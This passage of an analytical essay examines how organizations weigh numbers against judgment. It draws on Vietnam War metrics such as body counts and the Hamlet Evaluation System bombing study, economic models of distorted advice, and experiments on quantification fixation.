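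A table in the CIA's *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* gives the compromise total as 299,000 to 334,000. The agreed estimate lists the self-defense forces, the village militia at the center of the argument, as "unquantified", so they add nothing to the total.

MACV left the militia out because it treated its list of enemy forces as a list of people whom American soldiers could lawfully kill, and Westmoreland didn't consider the irregulars real soldiers. That definition is defensible, but the body count included dead militia. If American troops killed 100 people, 40 of them militia, and MACV subtracted all 100 from a force that excluded militia, it would overstate the decline by 40. Repeated over a year, the mistake could produce an apparent crossover while the fighting force was still growing.

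At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. That April, in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, Wheeler (1968) warned the new Secretary of Defense that the CIA was about to estimate total enemy strength at 480,000 to 615,000, about twice the agreed figure. He complained that the CIA was using essentially the same evidence as before. If he was right, the estimate doubled mostly because analysts changed whom they counted.

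Politics played some part. When Westmoreland later sued CBS for libel over its broadcast, MACV's chief of intelligence and the head of its order-of-battle section both testified that he had kept the number at or below 300,000 for political reasons. War on the Rocks' *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong* reports this testimony but says there is still room for doubt. Adams's peers and superiors at the CIA thought his case needed considerably more research before the agency could challenge MACV decisively, according to an internal account the CIA has released.

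This is weak evidence for legibility bias, because both sides had numbers. MACV preferred the lower count, and the higher one would have been embarrassing to publish after months of reporting progress.

### More indicators than anyone could use

MACV's monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports covered force ratios, enemy incidents, air sorties, lost weapons, the security of roads and bases, control of population and territory, and hamlet defenses. Daddis writes that MACV "went about measuring everything and, in a real sense, measured nothing." By his account, the headquarters had accepted McNamara's advice to measure everything measurable, but few people there analyzed the data for trends or connected them to the war's aims.

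He doesn't entirely reject the popular story. After Honolulu, he writes, an informal hierarchy developed among the indicators, and figures on enemy dead mattered most in 1966. In its evaluation for that March, MACV claimed progress, citing 27 percent more battalion-size operations, 17 percent more Viet Cong killed and 16 percent more air strike sorties. Two of these figures measure American activity, and the third measures killing. MACV's staff claimed progress even though they had also considered what they couldn't count, and admitted in the same report that the enemy's strength was "largely undiminished" and its will to continue "essentially unshaken".

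Critics of attrition made their case in words rather than numbers. In March 1966 a study group working for the Army's chief of staff concluded that the critical actions took place in villages, districts and provinces, and that the war had to be won there. The Marines, who were placing small units in villages, made a similar argument. Marine general Victor Krulak wrote to McNamara that the signs of progress in this work might be "harder to quantify" but meant more than body counts. He called the number of Viet Cong killed "a dubious index of success", because killing them might do more harm than good if it also devastated friendly areas.

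Westmoreland had the Army study downgraded to a "conceptual document", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised McNamara to restrict its circulation. Westmoreland thought that the war had moved to a stage in which large enemy units could overrun the country, and that the Marines' method needed too many troops and left those units free to attack. Nothing in these objections suggests that more figures in the study would have changed his mind, so the episode is not good evidence of legibility bias.

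### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Pacification got its own measure in January 1967, when the Hamlet Evaluation System began. At first, American district advisers graded hamlets from A to E based on their own impressions. These grades were still subjective, and two studies in 1968 found that they didn't always match actual conditions.

The United States then hired a consulting firm to design a more objective version, which ran from July 1969 to 1973. Advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and some quarterly. They worked with South Vietnamese district and province heads, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents. A mainframe computer calculated the grade from the advisers' answers, so the advisers no longer chose it themselves.

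As Dell and Querubin describe it, the program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and scored each group separately. It started with all five grades equally likely, then updated their probabilities by Bayes's rule, using a table of how likely each answer was in a hamlet of each grade. For an invented question about whether insurgents collected taxes last month, the chance of a "no" might be 90 percent in an A hamlet, 70 in a B, 50 in a C, 30 in a D and 10 in an E. After a "no", the probabilities of the five grades would be 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 percent. With 5 points for an A down to 1 for an E, the expected score would be 3.8, which the program would round to 4, a B.

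The computer then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade remained. It averaged pairs and rounded the result down. Scores of 4.7 and 4.49 became 5 and 4, which gave a B, but if the second score had been 4.5, it would have become 5 and the grade would have been an A. The computer did not output the unrounded scores.

The tables of probabilities came from a survey of military officers, whose answers varied widely. The designers discarded answers more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. The more objective score therefore still depended on subjective judgments, which were now built into the program. Because the probabilities were classified, advisers couldn't tell which answer would push a hamlet over a threshold, which made it hard to manipulate the grade precisely.

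David Donovan, who saw data being collected during his tour in Vietnam, wrote that overworked advisers rushed or delegated the task and inflated their answers over time to suggest progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste was plausibly common but doubt that inflation was widespread, because scores tended to fall during the period they studied.

### What the rounding revealed about bombing

Air Force planners considered a hamlet's grade, among other factors, when they assigned weekly missions. Bombed and unbombed hamlets are hard to compare, since planners may have chosen places where the insurgency was already growing. The rounding of scores to grades avoids this problem, because hamlets just below a threshold received a worse grade than nearly identical hamlets just above it.

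Dell and Querubin recovered the probability tables from uncataloged documents, recomputed the unrounded scores and compared about 12,200 hamlets near a threshold. In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below the threshold than for those just above it, against an average of 28 percent. There was no such gap in strikes before the scoring, or for scores from 1969, when the computer calculated grades but nobody circulated them, so the printed grade itself affected where strikes occurred.

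The table gives the estimated effect of going from no strikes to the average level, which was strikes in 26 percent of months until the American withdrawal.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organization active | 25% | +25 points |
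| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Village committee fully staffed | 84% | −21 points |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

Village guerrilla squads consisted of local people, so the increase there suggests that bombing created new insurgents and didn't just attract existing ones from elsewhere. The estimates are imprecise. The standard error for the guerrilla squads implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 49 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Much of the data came from the same questionnaires as the grades, but separate military records and opinion surveys showed a similar pattern. The results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a marginally worse grade, not to strikes where planners had detailed intelligence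 about a valuable target.

Bombing worsened security, which lowered the next quarter's grade and made further bombing more likely. Recorded Viet Cong deaths also rose in the more heavily bombed places, so an officer who judged progress by the body count would have seen success where the insurgency was gaining ground. Dell and Querubin distrust the death figures because they were exaggerated and mixed civilians with insurgents, which is another reason not to base decisions on them.

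These findings bear out Krulak's warning, which he wrote years before anyone could test it. But DePuy was also experienced, and he thought the solution in Vietnam was "more bombs, more shells, more napalm." Any test against outcomes has to include his judgment as well as Krulak's. The case for listening to the Marines in 1966 can't rest on seniority or field experience, since the generals who disagreed with them had both.

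### Whether counting was the mistake

The hamlet data could have shown that the bombing was failing while it was still going on. The government had the probability tables and the answers, and the Pentagon had all the information needed for a comparison across thresholds, although economists hadn't yet made the method common. Robert Komer, who had directed the pacification program, wrote in 1970 that Vietnam was the "least solidly analyzed conflict in living memory" and that full use of the hamlet data might have to wait for academics.

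The Marines also kept counts. They tracked development aid and their work with local forces, and the CIA modeled the first hamlet ratings on one of their scoring systems. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between the Marines' region and the Army's. Those on the Marine side had fewer Viet Cong attacks and a smaller Viet Cong presence, and their residents viewed the United States and the South Vietnamese government more favorably. Other differences between the two services may have contributed, but the comparison gives no reason to think that an army has to stop counting to do better.

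Daddis considers officers' intuition alone as troubling a guide as body counts alone, and DePuy's verdict on Attleboro supports him. The stronger criticism of MACV is that it counted the wrong thing and then discounted figures that should have worried it, such as the share of battles the enemy started and the captured lists of militia. Better judgment would have helped mainly by leading someone to ask how the numbers related to winning.

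McNamara doesn't fit the last of Yankelovich's steps, in which a manager decides that whatever he can't measure doesn't exist. On 18 December 1965 President Johnson asked him whether it was true that no military action could make victory certain. "That's right," McNamara answered. "We have been too optimistic." Less than two months later, in Honolulu, he endorsed the goal of reaching the crossover point within the year. In September 1966 he reported to Johnson that pacification had made "negligible" progress. He set a numerical target despite his doubts, and the target influenced what his officers reported.

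## Economic models of how judgment is lost before the decision

An organization can disregard sound judgment even when everyone in it reasons well and nobody prefers numbers for their own sake. Economists have shown how this can happen using simplified models of a few people who have different goals and know different things. In these models, each person does as well as they can given what the others do, and the economist works out what follows. Such a model can show that a manager who acts on a good score despite an expert's worry hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

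### An illustrative release decision

This example uses invented numbers. A software company must decide whether to ship a release with a 10 percent chance of containing a serious fault. An automated dashboard looks good for 90 percent of sound releases and 80 percent of faulty ones. The company's testers feel uneasy about 15 percent of sound releases and 70 percent of faulty ones, whether or not the dashboard looks good.

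Shipping a fault costs five times as much as holding the release. If the probability of a fault is p, shipping has an expected cost of 5p and holding costs 1, so the company should hold when p is above 20 percent.

Suppose the dashboard looks good and the decider knows nothing else. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a fault is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.89 = 9.0 percent,

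so the company should ship. If the decider also learns directly that the testers are uneasy, each term gets multiplied by the chance of unease:

(0.08 × 0.70) / (0.08 × 0.70 + 0.81 × 0.15) = 0.056 / 0.1775 = 31.5 percent.

Now the company should hold.

Next, put two layers of management between the testers and the decider. Each layer reverses the message a quarter of the time, turning unease into reassurance or reassurance into unease. The decider hears the original message if both layers pass it on correctly or both reverse it, which has a probability of 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The decider therefore hears of unease in 0.70 × 0.625 + 0.30 × 0.375 = 55 percent of faulty releases and in 0.15 × 0.625 + 0.85 × 0.375 = 41.25 percent of sound ones. After a good dashboard and a report of unease, the probability of a fault is

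(0.08 × 0.55) / (0.08 × 0.55 + 0.81 × 0.4125) = 0.044 / 0.378 = 11.6 percent,

and the company ships.

The decider took the testers' report into account, raising the estimate from 9.0 to 11.6 percent, which is all such an unreliable message can justify. Even one layer would have been enough to change the decision, since the estimate would have risen only to 15.4 percent. With two layers, the decider should act on reported unease only if each layer reverses fewer than about 8 percent of messages.

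Of 10,000 releases, 8,900 would have a good dashboard, and 800 of those would be faulty. Shipping all 8,900 would cost as much as holding 4,000 releases. If the decider heard directly from the testers and held whenever they were uneasy, the cost would fall to the equivalent of 2,975 held releases. Holding whenever the managers reported unease would instead raise it to about 5,580, because so many of the reports would be false alarms. The decider is therefore right to ship even when managers report unease, although the company loses valuable information from the testers.

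The decider gave the testers' message the correct weight. People investigating the 800 failures would find that the decider had heard of unease before 440 of them, which looks like legibility bias, but the decider had also heard of unease before about 3,340 releases that turned out to be sound. The testers' judgment still passes the outcome test, since it would have improved the decisions if it had reached the decider intact.

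The decision to ship would be wrong if the decider had misjudged the managers. Suppose the decider assumes that each layer reverses 25 percent of messages, when it actually reverses only 5 percent. A report of unease then justifies an estimate of 23 percent, so shipping is a mistake. In both companies, an outsider would see a good score and a disregarded warning. To tell the companies apart, the outsider would have to apply the outcome test to the messages that reached the decider, not to the testers' original judgment.

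### Warnings from an interested party

The example doesn't explain why messages become unreliable on the way up. This may happen by accident, or people may shade what they pass on. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who must act on the sender's report. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the sender's choice of words doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check what is said. The receiver knows that the sender wants a slightly different outcome.

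Suppose a tester can see how serious a problem is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The decider wants to delay the release by one hour per point, and the tester always wants ten hours more. If the decider took reports literally, a tester who saw 40 would report 50. The decider would learn to subtract ten, the tester would then add twenty, and so on, until no precise figure was believable.

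A rough report can still be believable. If the tester reports only whether the problem is below or above 30, the decider picks the middle of the range and delays by 15 or 65 hours. A tester who sees exactly 30 would like a 40-hour delay, which is equally far from both. A tester who sees less prefers the short delay and one who sees more prefers the long one, so the tester never gains by lying. If the tester wanted only five extra hours, the report could have up to three believable categories. If the tester wanted 25 or more, no report would be believable, and the decider would delay by 50 hours regardless.

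Crawford and Sobel proved that communication always takes this form under fairly general assumptions, with the sender in effect revealing only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in one of the proofs, but the theorem still holds. In the most informative outcome, the receiver does better the more similar the two people's preferences are. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if the two want the same thing, but talk conveys no useful information if their interests are directly opposed.

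Stating the warning as a number wouldn't help, because a tester can exaggerate with a score of 72 as easily as with the word "serious". The dashboard has an advantage only if the tester can't change it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts cheap talk at one end of a continuum and models in which people can withhold evidence but can't falsify it at the other. A decider who gives more weight to a score than to a tester may therefore be favoring evidence that is easier to check, rather than numbers as such. The two preferences are easy to confuse because numbers and checkable evidence overlap a good deal in practice.

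The model probably overstates how much gets lost among colleagues. Johannes Abeler and coauthors combined data from 90 experimental studies and found that people lie surprisingly little, mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest. If a tester's sincere estimate is always ten hours too high, the decider can subtract ten. People also have other ways to communicate, and Kartik (2003) points out in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* that misreporting through some of them carries a penalty. Refusing to sign a release form, for example, exposes a tester to a risk that grumbling doesn't.

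Advisers can distort their advice even when they agree with the boss about which project is best. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the adviser knows more than the boss about several projects, and the boss can choose one or reject them all. The adviser values that last option less than the boss does. An adviser who fears rejection may therefore recommend the project that looks better to the boss, even if both of them would be better off with another. For example, an engineer might propose the design with better benchmark results, without telling the boss that they think an untested design is better, because the boss would otherwise fund neither.

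### Information that nobody gathers

Crawford and Sobel assumed that the sender already has information, but Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, asked whether anyone would bother to gather it. He wanted to explain why big banks that buy small ones tend to cut lending to small businesses, a pattern that others have examined with loan records. He later wrote that his notion of soft information follows the economist Friedrich Hayek, who in 1945 described knowledge that by its nature can't enter into statistics.

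Stein's 2000 working paper gives the example of a loan officer in Little Rock who works hard to find out which local businesses deserve credit. Somebody higher up decides that prospects are better in Tulsa and moves the money there. The officer can't prove what he has learned, so his work is wasted. If he expects this, he will do less of it. If he ran his own small bank, he would always have some money to lend based on what he knew.

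In the model, a firm has four units of capital and two divisions with two projects each. Every project is equally likely to be good or bad. A manager who makes an effort may learn which of the division's projects are good. Managers invest their capital as well as they can, but they want as much of it as possible, so they would always claim that both their projects were good. The chief executive therefore can't rely on anything they say without proof. The chief executive sometimes finds out that a division has two good projects, and gives it all the capital if the other division has fewer.

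Research helps a manager only when one project is good and the other is bad, since otherwise the choice makes no difference. In that case, the other division has a one-in-four chance of having two good projects. If the chief executive always notices and moves the capital there, research is worth a quarter less to the manager than with a guaranteed budget. But moving capital to the better division is also a benefit, so Stein concludes only that two small firms may do better than one hierarchy. Which does better depends largely on how strongly managers' effort responds to incentives.

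Hard information reverses the result. A manager who can prove that a project is good may win a larger budget, which makes research much more attractive. In Stein's numerical example, a bad project returns 5 cents on one dollar, and a good project returns 10 cents on one dollar or 19 cents on two. Choosing better between two projects is worth only 2 cents to a manager. If the findings are nearly always provable, the chance of winning more capital adds roughly ten times that. Managers in a hierarchy then do more research than they would in a small firm, and the hierarchy also allocates capital better.

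The evidence that reaches the top will be accurate but selective. A manager who can prove that both projects are bad keeps quiet, and the chief executive can't distinguish this silence from that of a manager who has no proof of anything. If managers get provable findings half the time, then by Stein's formula silence raises the probability that both projects are bad from 25 percent to only 40 percent.

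Stein also considers managers who can choose which kind of information to look for. Using his figures, and assuming that findings can always be proved, a manager would look for documented evidence even if that search were only a tenth as likely to succeed as a search for the other kind. Most of the manager's gain is taken from the other division, so the firm gains far less. Stein expects managers in such firms to end up "working extremely hard at creating the wrong kind of information." The decision-maker could then receive a long report with no warning in it because nobody spent the time to notice what was wrong, and a later inquiry would find no ignored warnings.

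The number of management layers also matters, because a boss has less reason to investigate when a subordinate is well informed, and the boss's interventions discourage the subordinate. Stein concludes that removing a layer of middle managers can make the people above and below it work harder, and that extra layers do more harm when information is soft.

Garrett, in *Segment information production and the diversification discount*, tested the idea on a broad sample of firms from 1985 to 2003. Firms that spent more on research and advertising, which Garrett took as signs of soft information, were less likely to have several divisions. That agrees with Stein, but the proxies are crude. For example, a drug company spends heavily on research but also produces a lot of documented trial data.

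### Effort that moves to the measured task

Stein's managers neglect soft information because hard information wins them capital. Ordinary pay can have a similar effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared they would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills on the test.

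In the model, a worker divides time between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. The more time the worker spends on one task, the harder it is to spend time on the other. Unlike most earlier models, this one assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and are willing to divide that work between the tasks as the employer asks.

Suppose a tester will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage. Some of those hours go to running automated checks, which the company can count, and the rest go to using the product and noticing what feels wrong. Suppose also that the value of the work is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other, so both are essential. An even split is worth 20 × 20 = 400. If the company adds even a small bonus for each automated check, the tester earns more by spending every hour on checks, and the value falls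 to 40 × 0 = 0, so the company does better by paying no bonus.

The algebra gives the same answer. When each hour spent on one task is an hour taken from the other, the best rate of pay for the measured task is B₁ − B₂, where B₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour on the measured task and B₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task. If the worker's time is well divided, these values are equal and the best rate is zero. This is true even if the measure is perfectly accurate, so better measurement wouldn't solve the problem.

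If an employer can split the work, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person and the hardest, such as hands-on testing, to another. The employer can then reward the first person strongly without drawing the second away from testing.

Pay at fast-food chains is consistent with the model. Burger King and McDonald's owned about 30 percent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that a bonus for monthly sales could lead a salaried manager to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which the company owns and can't easily measure. A franchisee owns that value and so has a reason to protect it. In a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast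 (1999) reported evidence that workers shift effort toward whatever their employer pays for.

But the employer in this model foresees the problem and weakens the reward, so the model doesn't explain why an organization would strongly reward a number while depending on work it can't measure. The 25th Infantry Division's contest in Vietnam gave points for possible enemy bodies and none for winning over a village. Platoons that responded to those points behaved as the model predicts, but the officers who designed the contest did not. They may have misjudged what mattered, or their own superior may have wanted a high body count.

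### Reports that match the boss's opinion

An employer who can't measure a job's results can ask a supervisor to judge the work instead. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this gives workers a reason to agree with the supervisor. In the simple account of the model in Overcoming Bias' blog post *Why Yes Men*, a boss wants to estimate something, and a worker who makes an effort can get a better estimate than the boss's own. Nobody will ever learn the true value, so the boss can reward effort only by paying more when the worker's estimate is close to the boss's. Workers then have a reason to find out what the boss thinks.

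Suppose a tester puts the chance of a fault at 30 percent, then learns that the boss's guess is 10 percent. The tester does best by reporting 10 percent. A tester who has only a hint of the boss's view might report 20 percent. A boss who suspects this can't correct for it without knowing how strong the hint was. The boss also learns little from agreement, because the tester may just be repeating the boss's opinion.

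This could favor a dashboard even if nobody prefers numbers. A good score that everyone can see is a strong clue to what the boss believes, so a tester who wants to agree with the boss will give a report that matches the score. The boss would then have a good score and a reassuring report, but only one independent piece of evidence.

Prendergast finds that a firm may prefer to give up incentive pay to keep workers honest, even though they then have less reason to make an effort. In the model, decisions are also more centralized than they would be if workers had no wish to conform.

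A post on Overcoming Bias objects that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide their opinion until the reports are in, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions known. The post suggests that these bosses have bosses too, who judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. That is plausible, but it is a different model. Kim and Ryu show in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that conformity isn't inevitable. When people alone know how good their own information is, they may defy an instruction so that others will think they are able.

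*Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Block, 2001) argues that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so yes-men are mainly a problem in government. Competition punishes bad decisions, but it removes yes-men only if rival firms have fewer of them, and a boss who can't check estimates has the same difficulty at every firm.

### Where the models disagree

The four models lead to different predictions, and an investigator with access to an organization's records could test them.

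| Why judgment gets lost | What an outsider should observe | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser wants something different from the decider | Deciders discount warnings more as interests diverge | Advisers whose interests are close to the decider's |
| Someone above can make the research useless | Little investigation of things that nobody can document | Fewer layers, and letting the investigator decide |
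| Pay depends on one task | Less unmeasured work after a bonus begins | Fixed pay, or separate jobs for measured and unmeasured work |
| The boss can judge reports only against their own view | Reports move toward the boss's opinion once it is known | Collecting reports before the boss speaks |

A remedy for one problem can make another worse. Requiring testers to document their concerns would help a decider who doesn't trust them, but if the problem is the one Stein describes, it would reward testers for writing up whatever is easiest to prove. If testers also received a bonus for each concern they documented, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts they would spend less time using the product.

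The models also differ on whether the length of the hierarchy matters. In Stein's model, extra layers do more damage when information is soft. In Crawford and Sobel's model and the simplest version of Prendergast's, judgment can be lost between just two people. If judgment counts for less the more layers it passes through, that is evidence for Stein's model or for plain garbling, as in the release example, and would be hard to explain by conformity to an immediate boss alone.

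All four models leave out learning from experience, at least in their basic forms. If faults show up within days of a release, a decision-maker can keep a record of which testers were right and trust them accordingly. The models fit better where outcomes come late, or where failures are too rare for anyone to build a useful record.

These models also leave out people who would rather not know. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who care in advance about how the future will turn out, and who choose how to interpret and remember public signals about it. A group of such people can end up denying bad news that everyone has seen. It might dismiss a bad number as readily as a bad feeling, so its denial isn't a preference for numbers either.

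In all four models, judgment is lost because of somebody's interests, pay or position in a hierarchy. None includes quantification fixation, the pull toward whichever option is better on the attribute given as a number. An experimenter can remove those three causes by running the format test on people who decide alone. If their choices still shift toward the option with the better number, none of the four models can explain the shift.

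## Experiments on how people weigh numbers against words

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran the format test on people who decided alone. Their 21 experiments had more than 23,000 participants, and they preregistered each one by recording their plans before collecting the data. Most participants answered a two-minute online survey for about 32 cents. This setup removed the causes described in the economic models.

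In the first experiment, 1,000 people imagined booking a vacation hotel. Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and had three stars, while Hotel Luxe cost $400 and had five. Half the participants saw prices as numbers and ratings as rows of stars. The other half saw ratings as numbers, 3.0 and 5.0, and prices as rows of cash symbols. Everyone knew that prices on the website ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from one to five, so they could easily work out that each cash symbol stood for $100.

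When the ratings were numbers, 51.6 percent chose Hotel Luxe, which had the better rating. When the prices were numbers, only 33.0 percent did. Each person saw a randomly assigned version, so the two groups should have had similar tastes. The gap of 18.6 percentage points therefore means that roughly a fifth of people, at least, would book a different hotel depending on which attribute they saw as a number. This is a minimum because anyone who switched in the opposite direction would have narrowed the gap.

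Chang and colleagues call this shift quantification fixation. They found it in most of the choices they tested, several of which appear in the table. The used-car experiment is from *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”*, which describes 13 of the 21 experiments.

| Option whose share the table gives | Its stronger attribute is the number | Its weaker attribute is the number | Gap in points |
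|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the better rating and higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Intern with the better management grade and worse calculus grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Conference site with better connections and worse sustainability | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Employee more likely to advance and less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Worker with the higher math score and lower angles score (paid task) | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
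| Charity with better finances and a worse culture score (in person) | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| The same charity (national sample) | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |
| Used car in better condition with a worse safety score | 62.8% | 23.6% | 39.2 |

The size of the gap varies a lot and is largest for the car, where safety was the attribute that lost out in one version. The same team ran all of these experiments, so they aren't independent replications.

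### Words that mean the same as the numbers

A fair test of format needs words and numbers to be equally precise, and the conference experiment came close. Participants learned that a committee had scored two sites from 1 to 5 for connectedness and for sustainability. A key, still visible when they chose, matched each score to a word, such as "excellent" for 5 and "moderate" for 3. Their choices still shifted by 17 points toward the site with the better number.

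The promotion experiment also had a key, and it added two groups who saw everything in one format. Its 2,000 participants chose which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95 percent chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70 percent chance of staying with the company. The other had an 80 percent chance of advancing and a 90 percent chance of staying. In words, the first engineer was "almost certain" to advance and "likely" to stay.

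When both attributes were numbers, 27.9 percent of participants chose the first engineer, who was more likely to advance. When both were in words, 32.7 percent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing only the chance of advancement as a number raised the share to 44.2 percent, and showing only the chance of staying as a number lowered it to 21.8 percent. People therefore made about the same choice whether both attributes were in numbers or both were in words, but mixing the formats shifted choices toward the engineer who was better on the attribute shown as a number.

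This fits the explanation that numbers are easier to compare, and it suggests a simple remedy. An organization that can't put a number on one consideration could describe the other in words too, at least in the summary that decision-makers read first. But this loses some detail, and the experiment tested the remedy only on attributes that someone had already scored.

All the experiments are limited because the words, symbols and bars represented scores, so participants compared hard information in two formats. A nurse's worry about a ward has no underlying score. Such soft information is harder to compare than a bar on a chart, which might make the shift larger. On the other hand, Chang and colleagues cite research showing that one victim's story arouses more sympathy than statistics about many victims. A worried nurse who speaks to the director in person may therefore have an advantage that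 a half-filled bar lacks.

### Choices with money at stake

Most of the choices have no right answer, since a traveler may reasonably prefer either hotel. In one experiment, though, participants earned money by choosing well. Each hired another online worker and got 5 cents for every trivia question the worker had answered correctly. The candidates were real people who had already played three games. Participants saw the candidates' scores in the Math Game, which involved mentally rotating shapes, and in the Angles Game, which involved judging the positions of lines. They did not see the trivia scores. One candidate might have 8 out of 10 in math and 5 in angles, and the other the reverse. One of the scores appeared as a number and the other as a partly filled bar.

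When the math score was shown as a number, 66.5 percent of participants hired the candidate who was better at math. That share was 54.5 percent when the angles score was shown as a number instead. Math scores predicted trivia scores better than angles scores did, so the second group made worse choices. It earned an average of 26 cents in bonuses, about 6 percent less than the first group's 28 cents.

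This is the closest any of the experiments comes to the outcome test. Favoring the number hurt participants when the less useful score was shown as a number, but helped them when the more useful one was. The bias's effect on an organization therefore depends on what the organization chooses to measure. Giving numbers extra weight may do little harm, and could even help, if the organization first measures whatever best predicts success, but the weight falls on the wrong things if it starts with whatever is easiest to measure, as Yankelovich complained. The participants could not know which score was the better guide, whereas an experienced manager often has some idea.

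The shift also appeared when people gave away real money. In two campus laboratories and a storefront in Chicago, 701 participants chose which of two environmental charities would receive a dollar. The team tried the same choice on Facebook and Instagram, with an advertisement inviting users to vote on which charity should get $1,000. The advertisement drew 236 voters instead of the planned 1,000. The charity with the better financial score got 48.3 percent of the votes when that score was shown as a number and 35.6 percent when it was shown as a bar. This gap is about as large as in several of the other experiments, but with so few voters, a gap at least that large would occur about 6 or 7 percent of the time if format made no difference. Chang and colleagues count this among the 20 experiments that demonstrate the effect, which overstates the strength of the result.

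Even when the stakes were real, they were small. The bonus in the hiring task could double a participant's pay, but the pay was only 40 cents. People might compare options more carefully if they could lose their job over a bad choice. In one supplementary experiment, participants had to look at the options for at least ten seconds before choosing, and their choices still shifted by 28 points. This suggests that haste isn't the whole explanation, although ten seconds is a short time to deliberate.

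### Importance, precision and memory

Readers may give a figure more weight because they sensibly infer that if somebody took the trouble to calculate it, it must matter. To test this, the team showed 500 people the layout of a restaurant listing with the values left blank. Some saw that the cost would be in dollars and the travel time in symbols, and others saw the reverse. When asked which attribute mattered more, 72.4 percent of those with cost in dollars said cost, compared with 76.4 percent of those with cost in symbols. This small difference is in the opposite direction from the one the inference would produce. The team could rule out only differences of more than about 10 points, but in the corresponding choice between restaurants, the format had shifted people's choices by 26 points.

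The experiment shows that people don't conclude that a figure matters just because it appears in a restaurant listing, but they might in an organization. If a company's executives only ask for figures on things they care about, a new employee can reasonably conclude that a figure in a report matters.

People may also favor numbers because they look precise. In another restaurant experiment, some participants saw a price range, such as $25 to $45, instead of a single price of $35. The choice shifted by about 20 points in both cases. The estimated difference between the two shifts was close to zero, with a 95 percent interval of about 9 points in each direction, so an impression of precision might contribute something but probably isn't the main cause. The experiment on choosing an intern supports this, since its numbers were ranges such as 93 to 97 percent and the alternative was a familiar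 letter grade.

Memory seems to matter even less. Participants who had just chosen a hotel recalled 93.3 percent of the values shown as numbers and 91.7 percent of those shown as symbols. The difference between how well they remembered the ratings and how well they remembered the prices didn't predict which hotel they had picked.

The possibility that people misread the bars is harder to dismiss. In a version of the conference experiment that used bars instead of words, the team asked half the participants to compare the gap between the two numbers with the gap between the two bars. The gaps were equal, and 77.6 percent said so, but 15.6 percent thought the gap between the numbers was larger and only 6.8 percent thought it was smaller. Format shifted choices by 29 percentage points in that experiment, more than the 15.6 percent could have produced even if all of them had switched.

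Misreading may still explain part of the shift in some experiments. In the national sample, the typical participant read a bar filled to 96 percent as 93 percent but read one filled to 85 percent correctly. An 11-point lead in financial accountability therefore looked like about 8 points as bars, and it is consistent to care less about an 8-point lead than an 11-point one. Chang and colleagues reply that such errors were small and ran in different directions across their experiments, so the errors can't explain the overall pattern.

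### Ease of comparison

Chang and colleagues explain the effect by what they call comparison fluency, the actual and felt ease of using information to judge differences. Readers can easily see that $400 is $300 more than $100, but to compare "excellent" with "moderate" they must first turn the words into 5 and 3, even when they have the key. People pay more attention to differences they can see easily, and give more weight to the attributes that differ.

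If this is right, numbers that are hard to compare should lose their advantage. The team asked 2,000 people to vote for one of two proposed parks, each scored on community benefit and efficiency. Some participants saw round scores of 75/100 and 25/100. Others saw the same proportions written as 51/68 and 23/92, which are harder to compare.

With round scores, 84.1 percent voted for the park with the greater benefit when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0 percent did when efficiency was. With awkward scores, the shares were 72.7 and 78.4 percent, respectively. The shift reversed, with people leaning slightly away from the option with the better number, although Chang and colleagues say that awkward numbers weakened the fixation. When the team repeated the test with different scores, such as 39/52 and 63/70, the shift shrank from about 34 points to 25 but did not reverse.

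Both results are evidence against the idea that people defer to anything numerical. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from ease, because an awkward fraction may also look odd and so seem less trustworthy. Chang and colleagues leave open whether people trust numbers more than words.

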